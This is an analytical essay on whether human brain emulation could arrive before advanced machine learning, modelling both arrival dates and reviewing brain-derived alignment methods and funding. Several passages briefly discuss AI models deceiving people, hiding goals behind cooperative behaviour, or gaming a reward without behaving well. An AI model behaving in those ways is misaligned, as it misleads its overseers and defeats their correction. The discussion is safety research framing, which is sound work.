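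These figures come mainly from tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks when it updated its measurements in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says progress is also getting harder to measure. The models did badly on the new tasks that called for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index.

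The gap between benchmarks and real work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the time horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work also doubled every four months, it would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Five months of data from one company are not conclusive, but they are a good reason not to treat 2030 as certain.

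### How earlier AI forecasts erred

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

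Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on employment or GDP so far. This matters for dates like Erdil's, which depend on AI actually doing the work and not only being able to do it.

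Longer-range forecasts have moved in the same direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, partly by comparison with the brain. Her median date for such an AI was 2052. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar threshold, was 2116 in the same survey. Respondents clearly don't have one stable date in mind, so a survey median is weak evidence about any particular year.

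Legg is an exception. In 2011 he first gave even odds of AGI by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, and he has hardly changed his forecast since. It looks impressive now, but it hasn't come true yet, and with many people making early forecasts, someone was likely to look right.

This record doesn't justify moving every AI date earlier. Todd's test covers one period of fast progress, when we would expect forecasts to be too slow. AI experts also used to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years, which produced decades of forecasts that were too early. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters have no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against. Still, the record suggests that AI forecasts have lately been too slow, while plans for brain emulation have been much too early. Taking the published dates from both fields at face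 value therefore probably favors emulation.

### From two dates to a probability

The probability that emulation arrives before AI depends on how much the ranges of possible dates overlap, as well as on the median dates. Medians of 2030 for AI and 2070 for emulation aren't enough to determine it, because either date could be wrong by decades.

A simple way to estimate this probability is to treat the waiting times for emulation and advanced machine learning, counted from the end of 2026, as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of each wait follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times because they can't be negative and because errors in estimating them tend to be proportional to the length of the wait. For example, if the median wait is 10 years, a wait of less than 5 years is as likely as one of more than 20.

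Each wait then needs a median and a spread, which is the standard deviation of the wait's logarithm. The spreads, 0.8 for AI and 0.6 for emulation, are assumptions, not estimates from data. With these spreads, a median wait of four years gives AI a two-in-three chance of arriving between late 2028 and late 2035, and a median wait of 45 years gives emulation the same chance of arriving between about 2051 and 2109.

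Emulation comes first if the logarithm of its wait is the smaller of the two. If the waits are independent, the difference between the logarithms also follows a bell curve, and its variance is the sum of the squared spreads, 0.64 + 0.36. That happens to be exactly 1, which leaves a very short formula:

P(emulation first) = Φ(ln(AI median / emulation median))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For AI in 13 years and emulation in 22 years, ln(13/22) is −0.53, and about 30% of the curve lies below that.

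| Median wait for AI | Emulation in 22 years (late 2040s) | Emulation in 45 years (early 2070s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (around 2030) | 4% | 1% |
| 13 years (around 2040) | 30% | 11% |

The 22-year column uses the date Schons calls optimistic, so its figures are closer to upper limits than to central estimates. The 45-year column fits the other evidence better, including the Metaculus forecast and Schons's own date once corrected for the track record of such plans. Using that column and weighting the two AI medians equally gives about a 6% chance that emulation comes first.

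The odds looked much closer to even a few years ago. In 2020 a forecaster could have combined Cotra's date of 2052 for AI with Sandberg's date of 2064 for emulation, giving waits of 32 and 44 years. With the same spreads, emulation would have had a 38% chance of coming first. Nothing in neuroscience since then has made Sandberg's date obsolete. Emulation's odds have worsened almost entirely because AI is now expected sooner.

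### Do the assumptions drive the result?

Wider spreads make it more likely that the technology expected later will arrive first. Increasing both spreads by half raises the 1% in the table to 5% and the 11% to 20%. The spread of 0.6 for emulation is not obviously too small or too large, since Sandberg's model implies about 0.4 and the range on Metaculus implies about 1.8, if that range is the middle half of the forecasts.

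The shape of the AI forecast has little effect on these odds. A log-normal wait with a median of 13 years gives AI only a 1% chance of arriving before 2029, whereas Erdil gives about 20%. A forecast can match both his median and his 20% if it gives AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, in which case AI certainly comes first, and a median wait of about 17 years in the remaining 80% of cases. Emulation's chance of coming first is then 31% if its own median wait is 22 years and 13% if it is 45 years, almost the same as before.

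The assumption that the two arrival dates are independent is more doubtful. Cheaper computing and better image-recognition software would help both technologies, so an early date for one makes an early date for the other more likely. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between the dates falls from 1 to 0.52, which makes the technology expected first more likely to arrive first. Emulation's best figure in the table falls from 30% to about 23%, and the 11% figure falls to about 4%.

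The correlation could also be negative. If machine learning disappointed its investors, some of the money and talent might move to brain research. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the 30% to only 33%, and the 4% to 8%. A positive correlation seems more likely, because a slump in AI would also take away much of the software and hardware that brain mapping depends on.

AI can make emulation arrive sooner without making it more likely to arrive before advanced machine learning. Today's AI already traces neurons, which speeds up work on emulation before advanced machine learning arrives. But the largest gains would come from AI that can design experiments and run a research programme, and by the time such AI exists, advanced machine learning would have arrived or be very close. An emulation that depended on such AI would be very early if it arrived in 2035, but it would still come after advanced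 machine learning.

Forecasts for emulation alone can therefore mislead. If the arrival dates of emulation and AI were independent, Metaculus's wide range for the first human emulation, combined with a median of four years for AI, would imply about a 10% chance that emulation comes first. Yet forecasters on the same platform gave emulation only a 1% chance of being the first human-level digital intelligence. The comparison is loose because different people answered the two questions in different years. Still, we would expect such a gap if many of the early emulation dates belong to futures in which AI did the research.

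The table assumes that somebody eventually builds an emulation, but in 20% of the runs of Sandberg's model nobody does. Allowing for that would cut the 30% to 24%. An emulation that arrived only slightly before advanced machine learning would also be of little use for safety. If it has to arrive at least five years earlier, the 30% falls to about 21% and the 11% to about 8%.

### What would have to happen for emulation to come first?

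For an emulation to arrive first, machine learning would have to stall. Some causes of a stall, such as chips no longer getting cheaper or investors withdrawing, would also set emulation back. Emulation would do best if AI kept improving at tasks with checkable answers but never acquired the judgement to direct its own research. Tracing neurons has checkable answers, so brain maps would keep getting cheaper while AI remained a tool.

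The weak results on METR's judgement tasks make such a future at least conceivable, and some AI researchers describe versions of it. 张 reports that three of them were asked why there might have been no explosion of superintelligence by 2036. Schulman suggested that each new model might impress people at first and then come to seem dull, because models would still lack judgement in research and engineering. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thought AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to carry that performance over to the real world. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, worried that further progress might need a fundamentally new method, which existing AI might be unable to help invent.

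Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, holds a milder version of this view. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at engineering for large GPU clusters within a few years, which would make experiments much easier, but doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. Patel answers such doubts by arguing that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that it could ask deep questions of its own. This is a good reply for AI research, since much of that work is trying combinations of known ideas, but it is less convincing for fields where a result takes years to check.

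Even if AI progress stalled, emulation would be more likely to arrive first only if mapping costs fell as Schons and others predict and neuroscience kept up. If the median wait for AI grew to 30 years, putting its arrival in the mid-2050s, emulation would have a 62% chance of coming first if its own median wait were 22 years, but only 34% if it were 45.

If an emulation were going to arrive first, people would see signs of it well before the 2040s. On the AI side, METR's doubling times would have to lengthen to years, or models would have to keep failing tests like Epoch's into the 2030s while their benchmark scores rose. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic would also have to fall back towards the old rate. On the brain side, a team would have to map many cubic millimetres of mouse brain for about $1 a neuron, including proofreading. Someone would have to build a validated emulation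 of a fly or a larval fish by about 2034, and one of a mouse by about 2040. Both would have to learn as the real animals do.

Without those results, slow progress in AI would raise emulation's chance of coming first only a little. If neither technology existed by the end of 2036, that chance would rise in the same model from 1% to about 5% for someone who now expects AI in 2030, and from 11% to about 16% for someone who now expects it in 2040.

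## Could alignment methods drawn from brain data arrive sooner than emulation?

Some alignment methods drawn from brain data will almost certainly arrive before emulation, and one is already in use. Researchers who study the inside of AI models borrow methods from neuroscience, and a laboratory can tune a small AI model on brain scans in about six hours. But recent studies of models tuned on brain recordings have measured how well the models predict brain activity or handle language, not whether they are safer. The proposals that deal most directly with human values need a theory of how the brain's reward circuits work, and they probably won't produce a usable training method before the mid-2030s.

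### Two clocks

Each proposal has to wait for scientists to get the brain data, and then for someone to turn a finding into a training method that AI developers will adopt. For example, before developers could use a discovery about how the brain represents trust, someone would have to express it as a quantity that training can raise or lower and test it on a large model. They would also have to show that it beats cheaper methods without making the model perform worse.

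An alignment method drawn from brain research can be developed and tested quickly if it needs no new brain data. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) uses an idea from empathy research that people represent themselves and others in overlapping ways. The method trains a language model to process statements about itself and about others more similarly. Tuning three models five times each took about 65 minutes. The researchers then directly tested a safety property by running each tuned version on 250 examples of a scenario designed to reveal deception.

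Projects that need new data will take much longer. Mineault and colleagues recommend several as targets for a coordinated seven-year effort, including better implanted recording devices, large recordings of natural behaviour and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. If that effort had started when they wrote, it would have ended around 2031. The projects would provide data and tools, so most of the work of designing training methods would come afterwards.

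Much of the field is also working on other problems. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025. The workshop identified three gaps in current AI: it can't interact with the physical world, it learns in ways that make it brittle, and it wastes energy and data. Of these, only the brittleness has much to do with safety.

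### Neuroscience methods for looking inside AI

Neuroscientists have spent decades working out what neurons do by recording their activity, changing that activity and observing the effects. AI researchers can do the same to an artificial network more easily, because they can read every connection and every unit's activity without noise, and can copy activity from one run of the model into another.

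In one method, called steering, researchers compare a model's internal activity on two sets of related inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements. They can then shift the model's activity in the direction of the difference to change its behaviour. According to Mineault and colleagues, this works surprisingly well in modern language models. Such methods could help an auditor tell whether a model's false answer comes from ignorance, a mistake copied from someone else or deception.

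This proposal needs no new brain data, and developers can apply it to the models they already have. However, many of neuroscience's tools are designed for noisy, partial recordings, a problem AI researchers don't have. Others suit networks with feedback loops, which most leading language models lack. Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas. Neuroscience has probably already made its largest contribution here, and further help may be modest.

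### Tuning AI on brain recordings

Developers usually train a model on what people write or on which answers they prefer. A brain recording also contains traces of how the person reached an answer. Mineault and colleagues propose using these traces as an extra training signal. A person hears a story or makes a decision while a machine records their brain activity, and the model receives the same input. Training then adjusts the model so that its internal activity better predicts the recording. The researchers hope that a model that processes a problem more as people do will also behave more as people would in unfamiliar situations.

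The recent experiments mostly use functional MRI. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned two small speech models on scans of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. They then tested the models on other people's scans. The tuned models needed about a fifth as much data from a new person to predict that person's brain activity as well as the original models did. With all the data, their predictions were up to 50% better.

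The brain-tuned models also improved at recognising speech sounds and types of sentence. Moussa and Toneva then tried a cheaper method, tuning the speech models on the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model trained on text. The brain-tuned models needed many hours of scanner data to match the Llama-tuned models on these tasks, and did not beat them.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained small language models to get worse at predicting brain activity while still predicting words equally well. Control models had the same training, but with the brain scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other language skills, the models with the brain-related information removed did worse overall than the controls. The effect was clear for two of the three model families, but weak or inconsistent for GPT-2.

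Merlin and Toneva also tuned models towards the brain data, and these models beat the controls in every setting. The original models, with no extra training, still did better than the tuned ones in some settings. They mention the hope that brain-like models will be safer, but they tested only language skills.

*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) adds evidence that the tuning captures something real about the brain. Models tuned on slow MRI scans also became better at predicting fast recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. This improvement would be surprising if the models had only learned quirks of the scanner, though the evidence is still limited to how well they predict brain recordings.

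The closest thing to a safety test is a study that tuned large language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect. Mineault and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that it may have used too little data, which is plausible because brain scans are very noisy. They recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, while they cooperate, judge other people or make moral choices.

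A volunteer who did two two-hour sessions a week would provide 100 hours of data in about six months. A well-funded team could therefore run a convincing test within about two years, and developers could use the method around 2029 or 2030 if it worked. Existing evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect, but the experiment is cheap compared with mapping a brain.

### Digital twins of the senses

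An AI vision system can confidently label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after a change too small for a person to notice. Engineers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and similar attacks work on language models. Animals' senses are much more robust, so some researchers want to copy whatever gives them that robustness.

The proposed route is to build a digital twin, a neural network trained to predict how an animal's neurons respond to what it sees or hears. Researchers could study the twin to find out what makes the brain robust, or train an AI vision system to represent images as the twin does. A twin is much easier to build than an emulation because it covers only part of the brain and imitates its responses without reproducing their causes.

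Digital twins have improved quickly. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They trained the shared core of their model on 15 hours of recordings from eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts that account for that animal's eyes, behaviour and individual neurons.

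Accuracy in this study runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best any model could achieve given the noise in the recordings. Models with the shared core exceeded 0.65 in every new mouse with less than half an hour of data from each animal, while models built from scratch needed more than an hour. The shared-core models also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns more accurately, although the training videos contained neither.

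The team then applied the model to MICrONS, the project behind the cubic-millimetre map of mouse visual cortex. Experiments there had provided only 42 minutes of training data on average. The shared core raised the accuracy from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. The model could also predict a neuron's anatomical type from its responses. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* looked for a mechanism in the same data and found that neurons tend to tolerate irrelevant changes in an image better than the neurons that send them signals do. This is a small step towards explaining robust vision as well as predicting it.

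More data should improve the twins further. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Its models kept improving with more data, but making them larger soon stopped helping. Better twins therefore require more experiments on animals, whereas developers can improve many AI systems by adding computing power.

Mineault and colleagues estimate how much recording is needed to build a twin that explains 80% of the variation that any model could explain. For the first visual area of the cortex, they project about three hours in macaques and eight in mice, and for V4, a later visual area, 26 hours in macaques. A single session with today's best probes lasts three or four hours, so recording enough data from the first visual area is feasible. These are best-case estimates because they apply to images like those in the training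 data.

#### Does the robustness transfer?

Unlike the work on language, some of these experiments have measured a safety property, robustness. In one study that Mineault and colleagues review, the responses of about 8,000 mouse neurons helped train an image classifier, and its accuracy on noisy pictures rose by 22.5%. In another, responses from only 188 macaque neurons raised accuracy under adversarial attack by about 10% to 21%. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that variability like that of real neurons also makes artificial networks more robust.

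But most of the studies in the review compared their networks with ordinary ones, not with networks that engineers had made robust. The standard defence is adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Mineault and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation, using a robust artificial network in place of the brain. With little training data, an ordinary student network classified 45% of attacked inputs correctly. A student that also copied the robust network's internal activity got 62%, and one with adversarial training got 68%.

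Combining both methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point. Developers could get about the same gain by doubling the computing power. In a second simulation with more realistic images, noise in the copied activity reduced the benefit and eventually removed it. Real recordings are noisy, although a good digital twin could filter out some of the noise.

Researchers also lack the most relevant data, on how real neurons respond to adversarial images. An experiment to collect it is feasible now. If the experiment went well, a method that adds some benefit to adversarial training could be ready in the early 2030s. The method would solve only a narrow problem, because an AI system can perceive the world accurately and still have harmful aims.

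### Mapping the circuits behind reward

Some researchers want to find out where mammals' social motives come from and give AI systems something similar. Mineault and colleagues explain that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two systems for this purpose. The learning system, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits set largely by genes and supplies the rewards that shape the goals the learning system develops.

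On this theory, an adult's values are too complicated to read from the brain directly, but the innate circuits that gave rise to them may be fairly simple. Byrnes wants scientists to work out the circuits behind social and moral intuitions, leave out the undesirable drives and build the rest into AI. The AI would then develop its values through experience, as a child does, from a similar starting point.

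In an essay for the think tank IFP, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years to collect the data by mapping the whole brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose these animals for their different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. Comparing the maps might show which circuits produce these differences.

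If work starts in early 2027, their schedule would produce the male mouse map by the end of 2028, labelled reward circuits in 2029 and all five brains in 2031. The plan is very ambitious. It implies about $30 million per brain, well below the other optimistic estimates for a mouse, and it relies partly on methods from E11 Bio, which Payne runs. A mouse map in the early or mid-2030s is more likely.

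#### From a mouse map to a training method

This route needs a map of a mouse brain instead of a human one, so it avoids most of the mapping an emulation needs. Mapping only the steering system might be enough. If that system were 4% of a mouse's brain, it would fill about 20 cubic millimetres, slightly more tissue than the American BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan by 2028. But a map of that region alone would cut off the long fibres that connect it to the rest of the brain. The region may also be complicated for its size, because most of the brain's genetically distinct cell types are found below the cortex.

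A complete map of the mouse brain, with every cell type labelled, would show which neurons send signals to the dopamine neurons, which help the brain learn from rewards, but not what those signals mean. A neuron that becomes active when a mouse grooms its pup could be responding to touch, smell, warmth or the end of the pup's crying. To find out, experimenters would have to record from the neuron and manipulate it while the animal behaves naturally.

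Research on songbirds shows that this can work. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. Researchers have traced this signal to areas of the bird's brain that store the memory of the tutor. But they had the great advantage of knowing what the bird was trying to do and being able to measure each mistake to within milliseconds. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well a mouse is caring for its young, let alone of human kindness.

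Comparing species would be of limited help because the proposal includes only one brain from each species except the mouse, and its two mice differ in sex. If the vole's wiring differs from a mouse's in thousands of places, researchers couldn't easily tell which differences cause pair bonding and which are peculiar to that vole. They would need further experiments to test each candidate.

Even a correct theory of the circuit would have to be adapted for AI systems. A mouse's reward might depend on the smell of its young, for example, but a language model has no sense of smell. Researchers would have to choose an equivalent for the AI system, then check that the system doesn't find a way to trigger the reward without behaving well.

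Marblestone and Payne criticise today's training for relying on people's approval of a model's answers, which they think leaves the model's hidden goals largely unchanged. They compare the resulting model to a sociopath who acts cooperatively but doesn't care about anyone. The criticism is reasonable, but it may also apply to their own proposal. A reward copied from a mouse still rewards behaviour, so a model could learn to earn it without acquiring the motive it produces in a mouse.

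If the map were ready in 2029, the theory took three years and the training method took one, developers could start using the result in 2033. If the map were ready in 2035, the theory took ten years and the training method took three, they could not start until 2048. The time needed for the theory is the least certain of the three estimates. The worm *C. elegans* is a discouraging precedent, although this project would need to explain only one system.

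### Inferring the brain's loss functions

A loss function is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, such as the number of wrong guesses about the next word. If researchers knew what quantity the brain reduces as it learns, they could use a version of it to train AI. They might not need a wiring map, because they could infer the quantity from brain activity and behaviour.

One method is to train artificial networks with different loss functions and see which network's activity looks most like the brain's. However, networks trained with very different loss functions often match the brain equally well. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a language model trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts about equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English. Scores on Brain-Score, a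 set of standard tests for vision models, have also been flat for about six years, while AI models have improved greatly at most other things.

Another method starts from the dopamine signal. In the simplest theory, dopamine neurons report how much better things turned out than the animal expected:

signal = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

Here "value" means the total reward the animal expects from then on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If experimenters measure the dopamine signal and know the values of the old and new situations, they can calculate the reward. For example, if the signal is 0.2, γ is 0.9, and the old and new situations have values of 0.5 and 0.6, the reward is 0.2 + 0.5 − (0.9 × 0.6), or 0.16. If the new situation's value is 0.4 instead, the reward is 0.34. Nobody can measure an animal's expectations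 directly, so the same dopamine signal is compatible with many different rewards.

Researchers can also infer rewards from behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. It works best on problems with few possible situations, and it usually assumes that the animal is pursuing its goals sensibly. An animal's rewards also vary with its age and circumstances. For example, water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but stops being rewarding once it has drunk enough.

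This last fact suggests a safety idea that developers could use without further neuroscience. An AI system whose reward for making paperclips shrank with each paperclip would have less reason to turn the world into them. Developers could soon use broad principles like this in AI training. There is no credible date for an exact account of what the brain's learning optimises, and it may well take longer than mapping one set of social circuits in a mouse.

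### Proposals that need a different kind of AI

Three other proposals on Mineault and colleagues' list would replace today's AI systems instead of improving them. An embodied digital twin would learn from recordings of an animal's or person's brain activity and behaviour, then control a virtual body. It would imitate a mind from the outside, so it has the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary. Cognitive architectures would combine AI models with programs that explicitly represent uncertainty and human-like assumptions. An evolutionary curriculum would train AI first on the basic skills that all animals share and later on abstract reasoning, in the hope of producing AI that people could domesticate.

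All three might be safer than current systems, but developers would take the longest to adopt them. They would have to abandon methods that work very well commercially, which they are unlikely to do until the new systems are nearly as capable.

### Is text enough?

AI developers may not need brain data, because language models already learn a great deal about human values from text, which includes enormous numbers of moral arguments, regrets and judgements of other people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) explores how to elicit moral judgements from these models without human supervision, which would make sense only if the models had already learned them in training. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves.

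Text is also much cheaper to collect than brain data. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second and many other behaviours about 10. In their survey of brain recordings, decoding text from MRI scans yielded about 7 bits a second and decoding speech from electrodes about 13. One EEG spelling system reached about 17, but they consider its method less relevant to tuning AI. In most cases, researchers would therefore learn more by asking a person a question than by scanning the person's brain. Mineault and colleagues accept that brain data would have to fill a niche, such as capturing intentions or intuitions that people can't put into words.

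The reply is that text records what people say once they have values, but not how those values formed, and different motives could lead someone to write the same sentence. A model can therefore describe human values perfectly without being guided by them, and may act on something else in a situation nobody has written about. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* concludes that language models have no equivalent of biological drives or feelings, and that developers therefore have to add guardrails.

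This reply is right about the limits of text, but it supports only some of the proposals. Scans of adults listening to podcasts don't show how values form either, since they record a few hours of brain activity in people whose values have already formed. The comparison with Llama 2 also suggests that a model trained on text can supply much of the same information. The reply is much stronger for research on reward circuits, which does study where values come from. The objection that text already supplies much of this information therefore counts most against the scan-based method, which could be ready soon, and least against the reward-circuit method, which probably can't be ready in time. Nobody has tested whether an AI system with mammal-like drives would apply its values more reliably in new situations.

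### Which could be ready first?

The table ranks the proposals by when developers could first use them, assuming they work. The dates are rough judgements based on the experiments that still need to be done.

| Proposal | Brain data still needed | Measured so far | Earliest plausible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | None | Changes in AI behaviour | In use now |
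| Tuning on brain recordings | Tens to hundreds of hours per person, during moral and social tasks | Brain prediction and language skills; no effect in one moral test | 2029–2033 |
| Digital twins of the senses | Neurons' responses to adversarial images | Brain prediction; more robust vision than ordinary networks | 2030–2035 |
| Reward-circuit maps | A whole mouse brain, plus recordings during social behaviour | Nothing in AI yet | 2033–2048 |
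| The brain's loss functions | Tests that can tell rival theories apart | Similarity to brain activity | After 2040, if ever |

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly secure. The second and third proposals could easily swap places, since both depend on experiments that a few laboratories could do in a couple of years. Reward-circuit maps have the widest range because nobody knows how hard the theory will be.

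All but the last of these methods would probably arrive before a human emulation, for which a median date in the 2060s or 2070s seems reasonable. If advanced machine learning arrives around 2030, arriving before it is much harder. Only the interpretability methods would clearly be ready by then, though tuning on brain recordings could be ready just in time.

Whether these methods will work at all is more uncertain than when they would arrive. There seems to be about a 10% chance that, by 2032, brain recordings will make a leading AI system measurably safer than cheaper methods could. The moral-decision study found no benefit, text-trained models matched brain-tuned ones, and adversarial training did better than copying a robust network. But very few teams have tried to measure safety, and a single good experiment on moral or social decisions could raise or lower the estimate considerably.

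## Could more money, AI assistance or a pause change the order of arrival?

More money and better AI tools could each bring a human emulation forward by years, but it would probably still arrive after advanced machine learning. Extra spending can't shorten steps that have to happen in sequence, and the AI that would help most is itself advanced machine learning. A long pause in AI development could reverse the order. It would have to last decades if it began now, or more than a year if it began once AI could run most of the research. The best-known proposal, an open letter from 2023, was for a pause of at least six months.

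### How much money is there?

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at no more than about 5,000 when neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. The sceptical 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates funding specifically for emulation at the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, raised $3.5 million in a seed round, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors.

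Devices that connect living brains to computers attract far more money. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, raised in a single round 72 times as much as Eon, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Investors have put more than $2 billion into the six main American brain-implant companies, according to Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026). Some of this money may lead to better electrodes, but it won't pay for brain maps or models.

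Public funding is larger but hard to estimate. The estimate of about $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience worldwide looks low, because the American BRAIN Initiative alone received $429 million for fiscal 2026 (Society for Neuroscience, 2026). A footnote in the memo gives an AI model's estimate of $2–4 billion a year. At that level, a $100 billion human brain map would take 25 to 50 years of the world's funding, compared with 200 years at $0.5 billion a year.

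American funding is also unstable, which makes ten-year projects hard for laboratories to plan. Of the $429 million, $195 million came from the 21st Century Cures Act, whose funding ends after fiscal 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. A similar drop contributed to an effective 40% cut in 2024.

### What would more money speed up?

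*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* lists what funders could buy at different budgets. About $10 million could pay for mapping 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or for recording and mapping 5 to 20 individual insects to see how much they differ. About $100 million could pay for an insect-scale emulation effort, and $1 billion for a mouse-scale one. A human emulation would take more than $10 billion and an international coalition like the one behind CERN, "in about a decade or more".

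More money would buy more microscopes and technicians. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year by expansion microscopy would take 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers to build them and process the tissue. A three-month scan would need about four times as many of both.

Other steps cannot be hurried, such as preparing tissue, growing neurons and testing one species before moving on to the next. Hiring is also slow in such a small field, because new laboratories and specialists take years to develop. The memo's author therefore expects extra spending to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

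A simple formula shows how much the sequential steps matter. If they make up a share s of a project's duration, and money makes everything else k times faster, then

new duration = old duration × (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a human emulation would take 45 years without extra funding, half of that time is sequential, and a huge increase in funding makes the other half ten times faster. The wait would then fall to about 25 years. With the same error ranges as in the earlier comparison with AI, emulation's chance of arriving first rises from 1% to 3% if the median date for advanced machine learning is around 2030, and from 11% to 26% if it is around 2040.

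If only a tenth of the work were sequential, the wait would fall to about nine years and the chances would rise to 22% and 66%. Nobody has measured the share, but it seems closer to half than to a tenth, because much of the remaining work is finding out which biological details matter, and each answer determines the next experiment. A tenfold speed-up is also optimistic, since ten times the staff rarely finish ten times as fast. More money could therefore raise the chances a good deal if AI arrives late, but very little if it arrives around 2030.

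Brain-derived alignment can make progress with less money. Participants at the workshop that Rao describes estimated that $1 million could start a project to train AI agents to be more cooperative, using theories of how brains model attention and maintain the body's internal balance. They allowed one year for a first version, a second for testing and a third for scaling it to larger models. These are optimistic estimates from people who favour the work, and $1 million would not cover experiments on the largest models. But a three-year project can still finish before 2030, while a human emulation is unlikely by then however much is spent.

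### Which steps could AI take over?

AI already does much of the tracing of neurons, and by the time AGI arrives, proofreading the traces should cost almost nothing. AI could also choose more informative experiments, write faster simulation software and look for errors in a model. Before AGI arrives, it might replace some animal experiments. At the 2024 workshop, Patrick Mineault proposed training large models on neural recordings and experimenting on the models, which researchers can observe completely and rerun at will. He thought there might already be nearly enough data, about a million hours of recordings. But such a model can only help with questions its recordings are relevant to, and existing recordings contain little information about slow changes in synapses.

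Much of the remaining work is physical, since people or robots have to preserve, cut, expand, stain and image the tissue, grow neurons and test mice. The memo estimates how long this work would take if AGI arrived tomorrow.

| Stage | Physical work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the update rules | Growing and testing two to four batches of neurons | 3–12 months |
| Testing on mice | Scanning at least one brain and comparing the emulation with the animal's behaviour | 2–4 months |
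| Scanning a person | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the brain | 2–4 months |

The stages add up to 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months might be possible if simulations replaced most of the experiments, everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year more realistic.

Even this schedule may be too fast. A three-month human scan would need roughly 64,000 microscopes, which would cost $11–16 billion at current prices for a suitable design. Manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year, so they would have to expand production enormously while the neurons were still growing. With only 16,000 microscopes, the scan would take a year and the whole project 17 to 28 months. Two to four months of tests on mice also couldn't show whether an emulation stays faithful over years.

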